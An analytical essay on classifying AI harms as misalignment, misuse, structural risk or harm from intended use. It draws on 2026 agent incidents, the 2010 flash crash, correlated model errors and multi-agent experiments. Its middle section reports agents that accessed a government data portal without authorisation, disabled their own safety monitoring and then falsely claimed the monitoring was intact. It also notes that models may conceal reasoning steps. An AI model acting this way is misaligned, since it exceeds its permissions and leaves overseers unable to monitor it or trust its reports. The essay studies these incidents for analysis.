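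Now suppose the company's researchers discover the sleep problem, and the managers keep the training goal because viewing time brings in advertising money. The system has not changed, but it is now much harder to say that it acts against its developer's intentions, since the developer has seen the results and decided to continue. The case has moved from misalignment towards oblique intent. Viewers sleep as badly as before, so a system can be aligned with its developer and still be bad for the people who use it.

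The broad meaning of "knows" also has the odd effect that the same harm can be classified differently depending on which model causes it. A simple recommendation system may hold no information about sleep, whereas a general-purpose language model was probably trained on thousands of pages about screens and insomnia. If the company replaced the first with the second and the recommendations stayed the same, the harm could count as misalignment instead of a mistake. As companies give ordinary tasks to more knowledgeable models, fewer harms will count as mistakes on this definition. Those that still do will mostly involve facts about the situation that the model does not have access to, like the user at the funeral, or the behaviour of other people and systems.

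It is hard to find out what a system knows. Researchers often read a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes out before it answers. CSIS warns that this evidence may be fragile, since research at Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that later models could omit, alter or conceal steps. Some behaviour also appears only over long tasks or repeated conversations, so a short test can miss it.

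A recommendation system usually writes no reasoning. Researchers can look for patterns in its internal calculations that predict which viewers will be exhausted, but finding such a pattern would not prove that the system uses it when choosing a video. Under the broad definition, the system only has to contain the information, but an engineer deciding what to change needs to know whether the system uses it.

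Another approach is to look for signs of harm in users. OpenAI has AI models review past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and check whether the chatbot did anything misaligned that might have caused it. The company uses mood only to choose which conversations to examine and does not train the chatbot to improve it. That seems wise, since mood would then become a new proxy, and the chatbot might flatter users to raise it. But the method can miss delayed harm. Someone who happily watches videos until three in the morning, for example, shows no drop in mood until the next day.

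### Agents that overstepped in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents took harmful or unauthorised steps while working on routine tasks. In one of the most serious, in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

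The task was harmless and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant harm, so this was not misuse. Whether it was misalignment is harder to settle, because that depends on what the agent knew. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models accessed government websites in ways "they were not authorised to". A model able to breach a government portal has almost certainly learned in training that it needs permission, so the breach looks like misalignment on Shah and colleagues' broad definition, and not harm from intended use. A narrower definition would leave more doubt, because the incident happened during internal training and evaluation, where an agent might treat a real website as part of an exercise.

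In the same statement, OpenAI promises to help governments deal with AI behaviour in cyberspace, "whether malicious or unintentional". This is close to the old choice between misuse and accident, applied to machines, and it also leaves out cases that are neither. For example, an agent that isn't trying to harm anyone may recognise that it lacks permission and carry on because its task is unfinished.

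Two incidents in October are harder to classify. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents at OpenAI weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during routine coding work. Both considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told the user it had left the monitoring in place. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents pushed too hard to finish the job. It also said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

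If the agents sincerely misread their instructions, they did not know, at least in the everyday sense of the word, that they were acting against OpenAI's wishes. Each incident would then be a mistake during ordinary use. But both agents had considered whether the safeguards should stay, which casts doubt on a sincere misreading. The false denial does too, although a model can also make a false statement about its own work by mistake. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, which doesn't depend on motive, an agent that knowingly disables monitoring is misaligned even if its motive is "benign", such as eagerness to finish.

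The October cases are probably misalignment too, though less clearly than the Medicare breach. The answer depends on whether the agents took the instructions as real permission or used them as an excuse, and OpenAI had not managed to explain their behaviour.

OpenAI also uses "misalignment" more loosely than Google DeepMind does. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. The framework covers, for instance, new ways for models to act without authorisation or coordinate with other models, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behaviour, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). But a model can surprise its developer without knowing that anything is wrong, and Shah and colleagues would call some such cases mistakes. The number of OpenAI's reports therefore doesn't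 measure how often misalignment in their sense occurs. The reports also might not reveal a gridlock, because each model's behaviour in a gridlock looks normal on its own.

These labels can affect who hears about an incident and when. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes another 2026 case, in which OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki. OpenAI had signed a European code of practice that set reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the incident did not clearly fit either category. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks and said nothing.

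### Malice, incompetence and incentives

One response to all these border cases is to let the categories overlap. Whittlestone and a co-author follow Zwetsloot and Dafoe in treating structure as a way of looking at any risk, and they apply it to misuse as well as accidents. For example, researchers may release a language model because journals require it or because it helps their reputation, and someone else then uses the model to produce misinformation. The last step is misuse, but that person had access to the model because the researchers had an incentive to publish. A research funder could change that incentive without knowing who would misuse the model.

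One author later put the argument more simply in the comments. When something goes wrong, the cause can be malice, incompetence or incentives, and it is often a complicated mixture of all three. The author thought it more confusing than useful to call an event misuse if it is mostly due to malice, an accident if mostly due to incompetence, and structural if mostly due to incentives, because it is unclear what "mostly" means.

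The Medicare breach shows the value of looking for several causes. If it was misalignment, OpenAI needs to train its agents differently. But Information Age reports that the agent also lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Better training would not fix the delays that followed the breach. OpenAI's security team took almost two months to document what had happened, and the company waited nearly another month before it emailed the Australian agency, whose staff did not notice the message until the next day.

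Overlapping categories make it harder to estimate how much risk belongs to each. Krueger estimates that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, yet he also recommends the *Clarifications* post as a good introduction. *Clarifications* points out that if structure is a way of looking at any risk, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of risk is structural. One can still ask how much of a given risk would be removed by changing people's incentives, compared with other measures. Krueger's estimate can be restated in those terms, as a claim about which measures work.

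Some cases involve harm from intended use alone. Whittlestone and a co-author describe scenarios in which competent people with no ill intent gradually hand control to increasingly advanced AI systems because that is the only way to remain economically and militarily competitive. Replacing them with kinder or more skilful people would not help, since the replacements would face the same competitors.

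## How did ordinary automated trading contribute to the 2010 flash crash?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company in Kansas used a computer program to sell a large number of futures contracts. Within fifteen minutes US share prices were plunging, and within another half hour most had recovered. Nearly $1 trillion in market value disappeared and came back, according to UC Santa Cruz (2016). No economic news that afternoon can explain such a quick fall and recovery.

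### Who was trading

The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. A futures contract fixes a price now for a deal that the two sides settle later. One E-mini is worth $50 times the index, so each contract represented about $55,000 of shares in May 2010. A fund that owns shares and fears the market will fall can sell E-minis as a hedge. If prices drop, it loses money on the shares but makes money on the contracts.

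All E-mini contracts trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic platform. Traders post offers to buy or sell at stated prices, and these wait in a list called the order book until someone accepts them. Anyone who wants to sell at once has to accept the highest offers to buy. A large sale uses those up and moves on to lower ones, so the price falls unless new buyers arrive.

To avoid this, funds use execution algorithms, programs that split a large order into many small ones and spread them over minutes or hours. The buyers are often high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell very quickly for a tiny profit on each trade. These firms hold few assets at a time and usually almost none at the end of the day. In normal times they are useful to a fund because they will buy when no long-term investor is looking to buy.

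Most of these programs followed fixed rules that people had written and did not learn from data as today's AI models do. The crash is therefore evidence about fast automated systems in general, and only indirectly about AI.

### From 2:32 to 3:08

The main official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, written by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading. Markets had been nervous since the morning. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, attributes this largely to worsening economic news from Europe. By mid-afternoon, sellers were having trouble finding buyers.

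At 2:32 p.m. New York time the fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its execution algorithm was programmed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale was going. The order took about 20 minutes to complete.

High-frequency traders, longer-term investors and arbitrageurs bought the first contracts. The arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought cheap E-minis and at the same time sold the matching shares, or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This passed the selling on from the futures market to the stock market.

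The high-frequency traders soon held more contracts than they wanted and began to sell too. With few other buyers, they traded largely with one another, in what the staff report calls a "hot potato" effect. In one stretch of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The high trading volume was a poor guide to how many buyers remained. By 2:45:28 the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day.

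At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The price had fallen by nearly 5 per cent in three and a half minutes. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

Many individual shares were hit hardest later. Falling prices had set off stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell a share once it drops to a certain price, and there were hardly any buyers. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. Such prices came from placeholder offers that dealers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones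 Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down nearly 1,000 points on the day.

By 3:08 most prices were close to where they had been before the crash. But between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades had gone through at prices at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 level. The exchanges cancelled those trades, but sales at half price stood because a 50 per cent drop was within the limit.

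### How the selling sped up

Selling faster when volume is high is usually sensible, because high volume normally means that many people want to trade, so a fund can sell more without moving the price. On 6 May, much of the volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, which the algorithm could not distinguish from many people wanting to trade.

Suppose traders exchange 20,000 contracts in a minute. The algorithm then sells 1,800 in the next minute, and at that pace it needs about 42 minutes to sell all 75,000. If volume rises to 45,000 contracts a minute, the algorithm sells 4,050 a minute and needs only about 18.5 minutes, so buyers have less than half as long to absorb the same order.

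The algorithm's own sales add to the volume. If each contract it sells changes hands five times within the minute, counting the first sale, that adds five contracts to the volume, and the algorithm sells an extra 0.45 of a contract in the next minute (9 per cent of five). Those extra sales lead to further sales, but each round is smaller than the one before. If unrelated trading stays at 20,000 contracts a minute, the algorithm's sales level off at about 3,270 a minute (1,800 divided by 0.55).

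If each contract changed hands twelve times instead, every sale would lead to 1.08 further sales, and the pace would keep rising until the order was finished. This happens when contracts change hands more than about eleven times each. The true figure for that afternoon is hard to know, and volume also rose for other reasons, such as frightened investors selling their own holdings.

The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, or roughly 2,600 a minute. If it kept to its target of 9 per cent of trading volume, the market traded an average of about 29,000 contracts a minute. The algorithm sold its other 40,000 contracts in the next few minutes, while prices were recovering.

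The fund company could have sold the contracts differently. According to the staff report, it had once sold the same number over more than five hours, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that considered price and time.

### What the trading records show

Kirilenko, Kyle and two colleagues (2017), in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, had unusually good data. All four had worked for the CFTC, as employees or contractors, and they used its confidential audit trail, which identifies the buying and selling accounts in every E-mini trade. An early version of their work contributed to the staff report. Traders in this market have no official roles, so the researchers sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded between 3 and 6 May.

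| Class of trader | How the researchers defined it | What it did on 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | The 16 most active accounts among those that bought and sold all day and held little | Made up 29% of volume, but never held more than about 4,000 contracts |
| Market Makers | Other accounts with the same pattern | Made up 9% of volume, and never held more than 1,500 contracts |
| Fundamental Sellers | Ended the day as net sellers, by at least 15% of what they traded | Outsold the Fundamental Buyers by about 30,000 contracts in the minutes before the crash |
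| Fundamental Buyers | Ended the day as net buyers, by at least 15% of what they traded | Bought too little to match the sellers |
| Opportunistic Traders | Everyone else who traded at least 10 contracts | Bought most of the difference, probably while selling shares |
| Small Traders | Traded fewer than 10 contracts a day | Made up a negligible share of volume |

The High Frequency Traders must have traded well over a million contracts that day, since total volume was more than double the usual 2.4 million. They and the Market Makers could pass contracts along very quickly but were not willing to keep many. Together they never held more than 6,000, less than a tenth of the fund's order.

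Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether these traders had behaved differently during the crash. They had classified traders as High Frequency Traders or Market Makers by their trading on the three days before, so the crash could not influence who was in each group. For every second, they compared the change in each group's holdings with the change in price. This relationship changed during the crash for the Market Makers but not for the High Frequency Traders. On ordinary days, too, the High Frequency Traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, at least over a few seconds.

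As the market collapsed on the Thursday, high-frequency programs traded in much the same way as they had on the previous three days. This finding is the best reason to treat the crash as harm from intended use. A firm that had watched its program on those earlier days would probably have seen nothing wrong with it.

The high-frequency traders may still have done harm. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while the price fell sharply. Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim that one caused the other, because prices and holdings affect each other. Their data also leave out orders that never led to a trade, so they could not see who had withdrawn offers to buy.

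### Was the fund's sale to blame?

Several critics thought the staff report had blamed the wrong party. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* calls it a mistake to blame a slow, long-term investor. It cites work by Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, who argued that sudden shortages of buyers or sellers are a structural part of modern markets. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* describes the order as "large but basically unremarkable", from a company that had made similar trades for decades. The staff report, however, found that the order produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year.

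Nanex, a company that sells market data, went further and argued that the fund's algorithm only posted offers to sell and waited for buyers, in which case it could hardly have pushed the price down. In a third paper, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen used the fund's own trading records and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which take the best available price at once. Nanex therefore seems to have been wrong, although the other half of the selling was more patient than the staff report's critics or defenders often assume.

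The fund's sale looks too small to explain the crash. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) used a formula for how far a sale of a given size should move a market, calibrated on about 400,000 orders in US shares. It predicts that the fund's sale would cause a fall of 0.61 per cent, but the actual fall was 5.12 per cent. The formula proportionally underestimates this crash more than the other four they studied. It doesn't account for the speed of the selling or the fragility of the market, and Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that unusually fast selling magnified the fall. If they are right, the rule that set the pace of the selling mattered more than the size of the order.

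Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the fact that US shares traded on about a dozen exchanges, with arbitrageurs keeping prices in line across them. They estimate that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY broke down about a minute before the pause. After that, the fund, which was selling only E-minis, had to rely on the buyers left in that market. They call their evidence "suggestive". In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates that trading through the breakdown cost the fund, which had been blamed for the crash, between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. That would make it one of the main victims.

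Aldrich and colleagues examined the order book millisecond by millisecond and also found that public reports of SPY trades began to arrive late at about the time the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labeled as late, and prices started to recover almost immediately. The researchers could not tell whether the delay was a symptom of frantic trading or had itself scared traders away. If it had scared them away, a malfunction also contributed to the crash.

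They also question how much the five-second pause helped. Before the pause, traders in SPY reacted to E-mini price changes within milliseconds, as usual. Afterward, this link disappeared until about 2:55.

Aldrich and colleagues still agree with the staff report that an unsettled market and the way the fund sold are enough to explain the crash. They built a simple simulation with two high-frequency traders and a third trader representing everyone else. In the simulation, the chance of a flash crash depended on the ratio of high-frequency traders to longer-term investors.

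These explanations are mostly compatible. The fund's sale was probably the trigger, and a price limit in its instructions might well have prevented the crash. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of changing one agent's behaviour, this crash therefore looks less structural than its reputation suggests. But the same sale would have done much less damage in a market with more patient buyers. Flash crashes also happened in 2013 and 2019, as Yueshen notes, so better instructions at one company would not have removed the danger.

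### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. US authorities accused him of contributing to the flash crash by spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone accepts them. For example, a trader who wants to buy cheaply might post many offers to sell. Other traders expect the price to fall, so they sell. The spoofer then buys from them at the lower price and cancels the false offers.

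One of Sarao's programs typically placed five sell orders a little above the market price. Whenever the price moved, the program moved the orders too, usually within half a second, so they were unlikely to be filled. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he switched this program on about 14 times on 6 May 2010. While it ran, its orders made up on average more than 20 per cent of all sell orders in the order book.

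Sarao's scheme was plainly misuse. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, and admitted making at least $12.87 million from the scheme over about five years. He was the second person convicted of spoofing US futures markets, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). In a settlement with the CFTC (2016), he also admitted manipulating the E-mini price on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash.

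Sarao manipulated the price on the day of the crash, but Aldrich and colleagues think it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash. They measured how the E-mini price moved in the five seconds after offers to sell built up, using 34 days of data from April 2010 to August 2011. By that measure, Sarao's usual 2,400 contracts, at the distance from the market price where he placed them, would have lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of one per cent). The market fell by about 500 basis points before the pause, roughly 37,000 times as much. Similar build-ups had appeared on several days in late April and early May without a crash.

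This is strong evidence, but an average over mostly calm days may be a poor guide to an afternoon when buyers were scarce. Experts for the government had concluded that large build-ups of orders far from the market price significantly affect later prices. Aldrich and colleagues concede that other firms' programs might have detected Sarao's orders and stopped buying, and that nobody can now rule this out. They argue that even if this happened, he could not have foreseen the result.

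Sarao's spoofing therefore probably played a small part at most. It could have mattered only through other traders' reactions, and those traders also had a genuine $4.1 billion sale to react to. The flash crash is still a reasonable example of harm from intended use, but not a pure one. Anyone who cites it should mention that a fraud was going on in the same market that afternoon.

### Why Knight Capital is a different case

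Another well-known trading disaster, at the US firm Knight Capital, had a much simpler cause. Knight handled share orders for its customers. On 1 August 2012, some of those orders triggered a defect in the program that sent them to the exchanges, and the program could no longer recognise when an order had been filled. UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* reports that the program sent out more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212.

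Knight traded more than 397 million shares during the failure and eventually lost more than $460 million, according to Advisor.ca. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC traced the failure to two mistakes. Knight had moved a section of the program's code in 2005, and seven years later it installed new code in the same program, which set off the runaway orders, according to Finextra.

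Knight's loss came from a malfunction, and correcting the code would have prevented it. Before the market opened that morning, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error, but nobody acted on them. The fund's algorithm in the flash crash had no comparable error, because it was selling at 9 per cent of trading volume, as instructed.

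## How can reasonable individual uses add up to a large harm?

The fund whose sale probably triggered the flash crash used an ordinary program for an ordinary purpose. Millions of people and firms do the same every day without disaster, so something has to turn many small effects into a large one. Five mechanisms can do this: harms that fall on other people, errors in the same direction, feedback loops, tight links between systems, and large numbers of users.

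### Costs that fall on other people

Suppose a town has 1,000 residents. Each time one of them uses a certain AI system, that person gains 1, but the town loses 2 in total, spread evenly over everyone. The user's share of the loss is only 0.002, and the rest is an externality that falls on the other residents, so using the system looks very worthwhile to the user.

If all 1,000 residents use the system once, each gains 1 from their own use and loses 2 from the combined uses (1,000 times 0.002), so each ends up worse off by 1. Explaining this to the residents may not change much, because anyone who stops alone gives up a gain of 1 to avoid a loss of 0.002.

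Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, built a small version of this problem for AI agents. Four copies of the same model each managed an electricity supply with a surplus by day and a shortage at night, like a house with solar panels. Each had instructions to keep its own electricity running. All four could draw on a shared reserve that refilled itself, but they could not talk to each other or see what the others had taken.

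The researchers ran the experiment with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. All three preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its maximum refill rate, but overdrew it when demand was 20 per cent above that rate. Within five to seven rounds, the reserve had on average fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest, and the agents later had less electricity for themselves.

Selfishness alone does not explain this result. The researchers calculated that the reserve would survive if its four users were selfish but patient, valuing each round at 95 per cent of the one before. The agents behaved more like impatient users. Elinor Ostrom and other researchers have also found that communities can protect a shared resource by monitoring one another and punishing overuse, but the agents had no way to do either.

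### Errors that no longer cancel out

Mistakes often do little damage because they cancel out. If 1,000 banks misjudge the housing market, but some are too hopeful and others too gloomy, total lending may still be about right.

Suppose there are N decisions, each with an error whose standard deviation (its typical size) is σ. The correlation between any two errors is ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the average error, which is the square of its standard deviation, is then:

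(σ²/N)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 banks, σ = 1 and no correlation, the average error has a standard deviation of about 0.03. A correlation of only 0.1 raises this to about 0.32, so the errors cancel out only about as well as those of ten independent banks. Adding more banks hardly helps, because the variance of the average can't fall below ρσ².

Banks that all rely on the same AI model are likely to make correlated errors, and using different models may help less than expected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

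Similar patterns appear in multiple-choice tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them, so models' errors may become more alike as the models improve.

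Voting among models is a common way to catch mistakes, but it works poorly when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but wrong answers often outvoted it.

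Choosing models that differ from one another can reduce errors a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how differently 38 models construct their answers, using a file-compression program to detect shared patterns in the text. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

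Some of the measured agreement may come from the questions, because even unrelated models will often choose the same wrong answer if it is especially plausible. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can change drastically depending on how independence is defined and which models and questions are used. This matters less to a bank regulator than to someone trying to explain why models agree, since 1,000 banks making the same mistake are a problem whatever the reason.

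### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of growing a single crop. The usual worry is that one disease could destroy the whole harvest. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a comparable shock.

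In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own ranking or buy a more accurate one from a supplier that sells the same ranking to both. The firms hire in random order, and the second firm hires the remaining candidate it ranks highest.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and a shared algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, their two hires are worth a combined 12.36 on average, compared with 12.42 if both use their own rankings.

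The loss arises because the second firm no longer gets a second opinion. When the algorithm overrates a weak candidate, both firms share the mistake. The effect in this example is tiny, and it disappears if the algorithm finds the best candidate 61 per cent of the time.

Raghavan has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) rejects the common objection that a shared hiring algorithm shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be unemployed however firms choose whom to hire. A candidate ranked second at one firm can still be the top remaining candidate at the next.

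Kim and colleagues' simulation seems to support the opposite conclusion. In it, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if each firm had chosen independently and at random. But every firm was filling the same kind of job, so even perfect judges would have rejected many of the same people. Hedden and Raghavan would add that the outcome that matters is getting a job, not an interview.

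They accept that a variety of algorithms can gather more information and give unfamiliar candidates a better chance. In principle, one large algorithm that combines many others could keep these benefits, though they doubt this is practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds that the total loss in a similar hiring market is limited, and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave.

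These reassuring results depend partly on the fixed number of jobs, because a job that one candidate loses goes to another. Nothing similar limits the damage when many banks make the same bad loans.

### The quantitative funds of August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares suffered unprecedented losses. They typically bought some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so that a general rise or fall in the market would hardly affect them. According to *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007), the funds were hit hard on the Tuesday and Wednesday, even though the market moved relatively little. Most kept losing money on the Thursday. On the Friday the prices of their shares largely recovered, but many funds had already cut their positions and missed part of the rebound. Some of the industry's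 most consistently profitable funds reported losses of 5 to 30 per cent for the month so far.

Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Funds with similar methods held many of the same shares, so they lost money as the sale pushed prices against them. Some then reduced their positions, which pushed prices further. Each fund looked well diversified because it held hundreds of shares, but the funds as a group were not diversified.

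Goldman Sachs' finance chief said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". On the usual bell curve, even one move of that size should not happen in the lifetime of the universe, so his remark is better evidence of faulty risk models than of bad luck.

Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative because they had no access to the funds' records and relied on simulations of a simple trading strategy. In a 2011 follow-up, also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, they found signs in transaction data of two bursts of selling, on 1 August and on the morning of 6 August. They also concluded that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew money from the market starting on 8 August. On either account, the losses had little to do with a breakdown in any fund's algorithm.

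### Loops that amplify

The funds' losses caused sales, and the sales caused more losses. Suppose a first shock lowers prices by s, and the sales that follow lower them by a further fraction g of that amount. The next round adds a fraction g of the previous fall, and so on. If g, the loop gain, is below 1, the total is:

s + gs + g²s + … = s/(1 − g)

A gain of 0.5 doubles the original shock, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. In the simplified flash-crash calculation, the gain was 0.45.

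The formula may also explain why a system can seem stable for a long time. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total effect only from 2 to 2.5 times the shock, but raising g from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it, from 5 to 10 times. Someone who watched the early increases could easily underestimate the later ones.

If g is 1 or more, the effect keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. This happened harmlessly on Amazon in 2011, when two sellers offered new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print genetics book. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that one seller's program set its price at 99.83 per cent of the other's, and the other's program set its price at about 127 per cent of the first's. Either rule would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent a round, enough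 to take a $106 book past $23 million in 52 rounds.

The price peaked at $23,698,655.93. According to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*, someone at one of the sellers then noticed and cut it to $106.23, and the other seller's program automatically followed with $134.97. Nobody had to buy the book, and the price rose only about once a day, so a person had plenty of time to step in.

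### Can careful organisations prevent "normal accidents"?

In other systems, trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. In 1984, Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack between them. Sooner or later, several small failures will combine unexpectedly, and the result will spread before the staff understand it. Perrow called this a "normal accident". At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, a small local problem quickly became a crisis, partly because the operators misunderstood what was wrong.

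The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of systems. Ten AI systems can interact in 45 pairs, and 100 systems can interact in 4,950. A company that tests each system separately checks none of these pairs. Adding safety devices can make matters worse, because they can also interact with the other systems.

Other researchers objected that some organisations run such systems safely for years. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations on aircraft carriers, where crews do dangerous and highly technical work under severe time pressure. Researchers attributed the safety records of carriers and air traffic control to expert staff, stable technical processes, constant attention to small problems, and leaders who gave safety a high priority.

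Researchers dispute how far this reply extends. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that its lessons are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original studies looked at units within larger organisations, such as flight operations on a carrier, and that these units may not represent the whole.

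The lessons probably transfer even less well to AI systems that many companies use. A carrier has a captain who can stop all flights, but nobody commands all the firms that rely on the same model. The technical processes are not stable either, since developers replace their models every few months. Perrow's theory is also an imperfect fit, because it begins with small failures, and harm from intended use may involve none. Tight coupling is still dangerous without such failures, because it leaves just as little time to respond.

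### Advice for a million people

Advice that helps one person can harm everyone who follows it if too many people do, as in Critch and Russell's example of bots that overcrowd Central Park. Suppose a visit is worth 10, minus 1 for every 50,000 visitors. A person who visits alone gains almost 10, but if a million people follow the same advice, each loses 10.

The total benefit is highest with 250,000 visitors, who gain 5 each. The bots could achieve this quite simply through scope sensitivity, which means adjusting their advice to the number of copies. If a million copies of a bot each advise one person, each copy could recommend the park with a probability of one in four. The copies would not need to know what the others were doing, and *TASRA* suggests that human overseers could help tell them how many copies there are, for example by limiting the size of a trial.

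Agents that know about the crowd can still crowd together. In the two-road experiment, nearly all the agents took the same road after being warned about other drivers. They needed a rule that would make identical agents behave differently, such as choosing at random. Counting one company's copies would also miss rival bots recommending the same park.

### Groups of individually sound agents

Researchers who study groups of AI agents have begun to test these ideas with language models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude.

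One of the report's experiments shows how small errors can build up along a chain. The researchers had a model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, they asked the model factual questions about the original article. It answered about 96 per cent correctly at first but under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost only about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers, which an editor checking a single rewrite might well have accepted. The model was GPT-3.5, and newer models would probably lose less.

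Discussion among agents does not always correct errors. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 15 situations in which agents shared resources, passed on work or made decisions together. In repeated discussions, the majority view could prevail over better-informed agents, even when the moderator initially opposed it. Agents also dropped plans that met the required standards when an agent with higher status preferred something else.

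Better instructions for the agents were often not enough. When several agents competed for cheap computing time, two of them could push each other's jobs forward and delay everyone else's. Warnings against unfair behavior often failed when agents still gained by breaking the rule and nothing in the environment enforced it. But some of Huang and colleagues' 15 situations involved agents that withheld or invented information for their own benefit. Those agents were already flawed, so not all of the results are evidence about harm from intended use.

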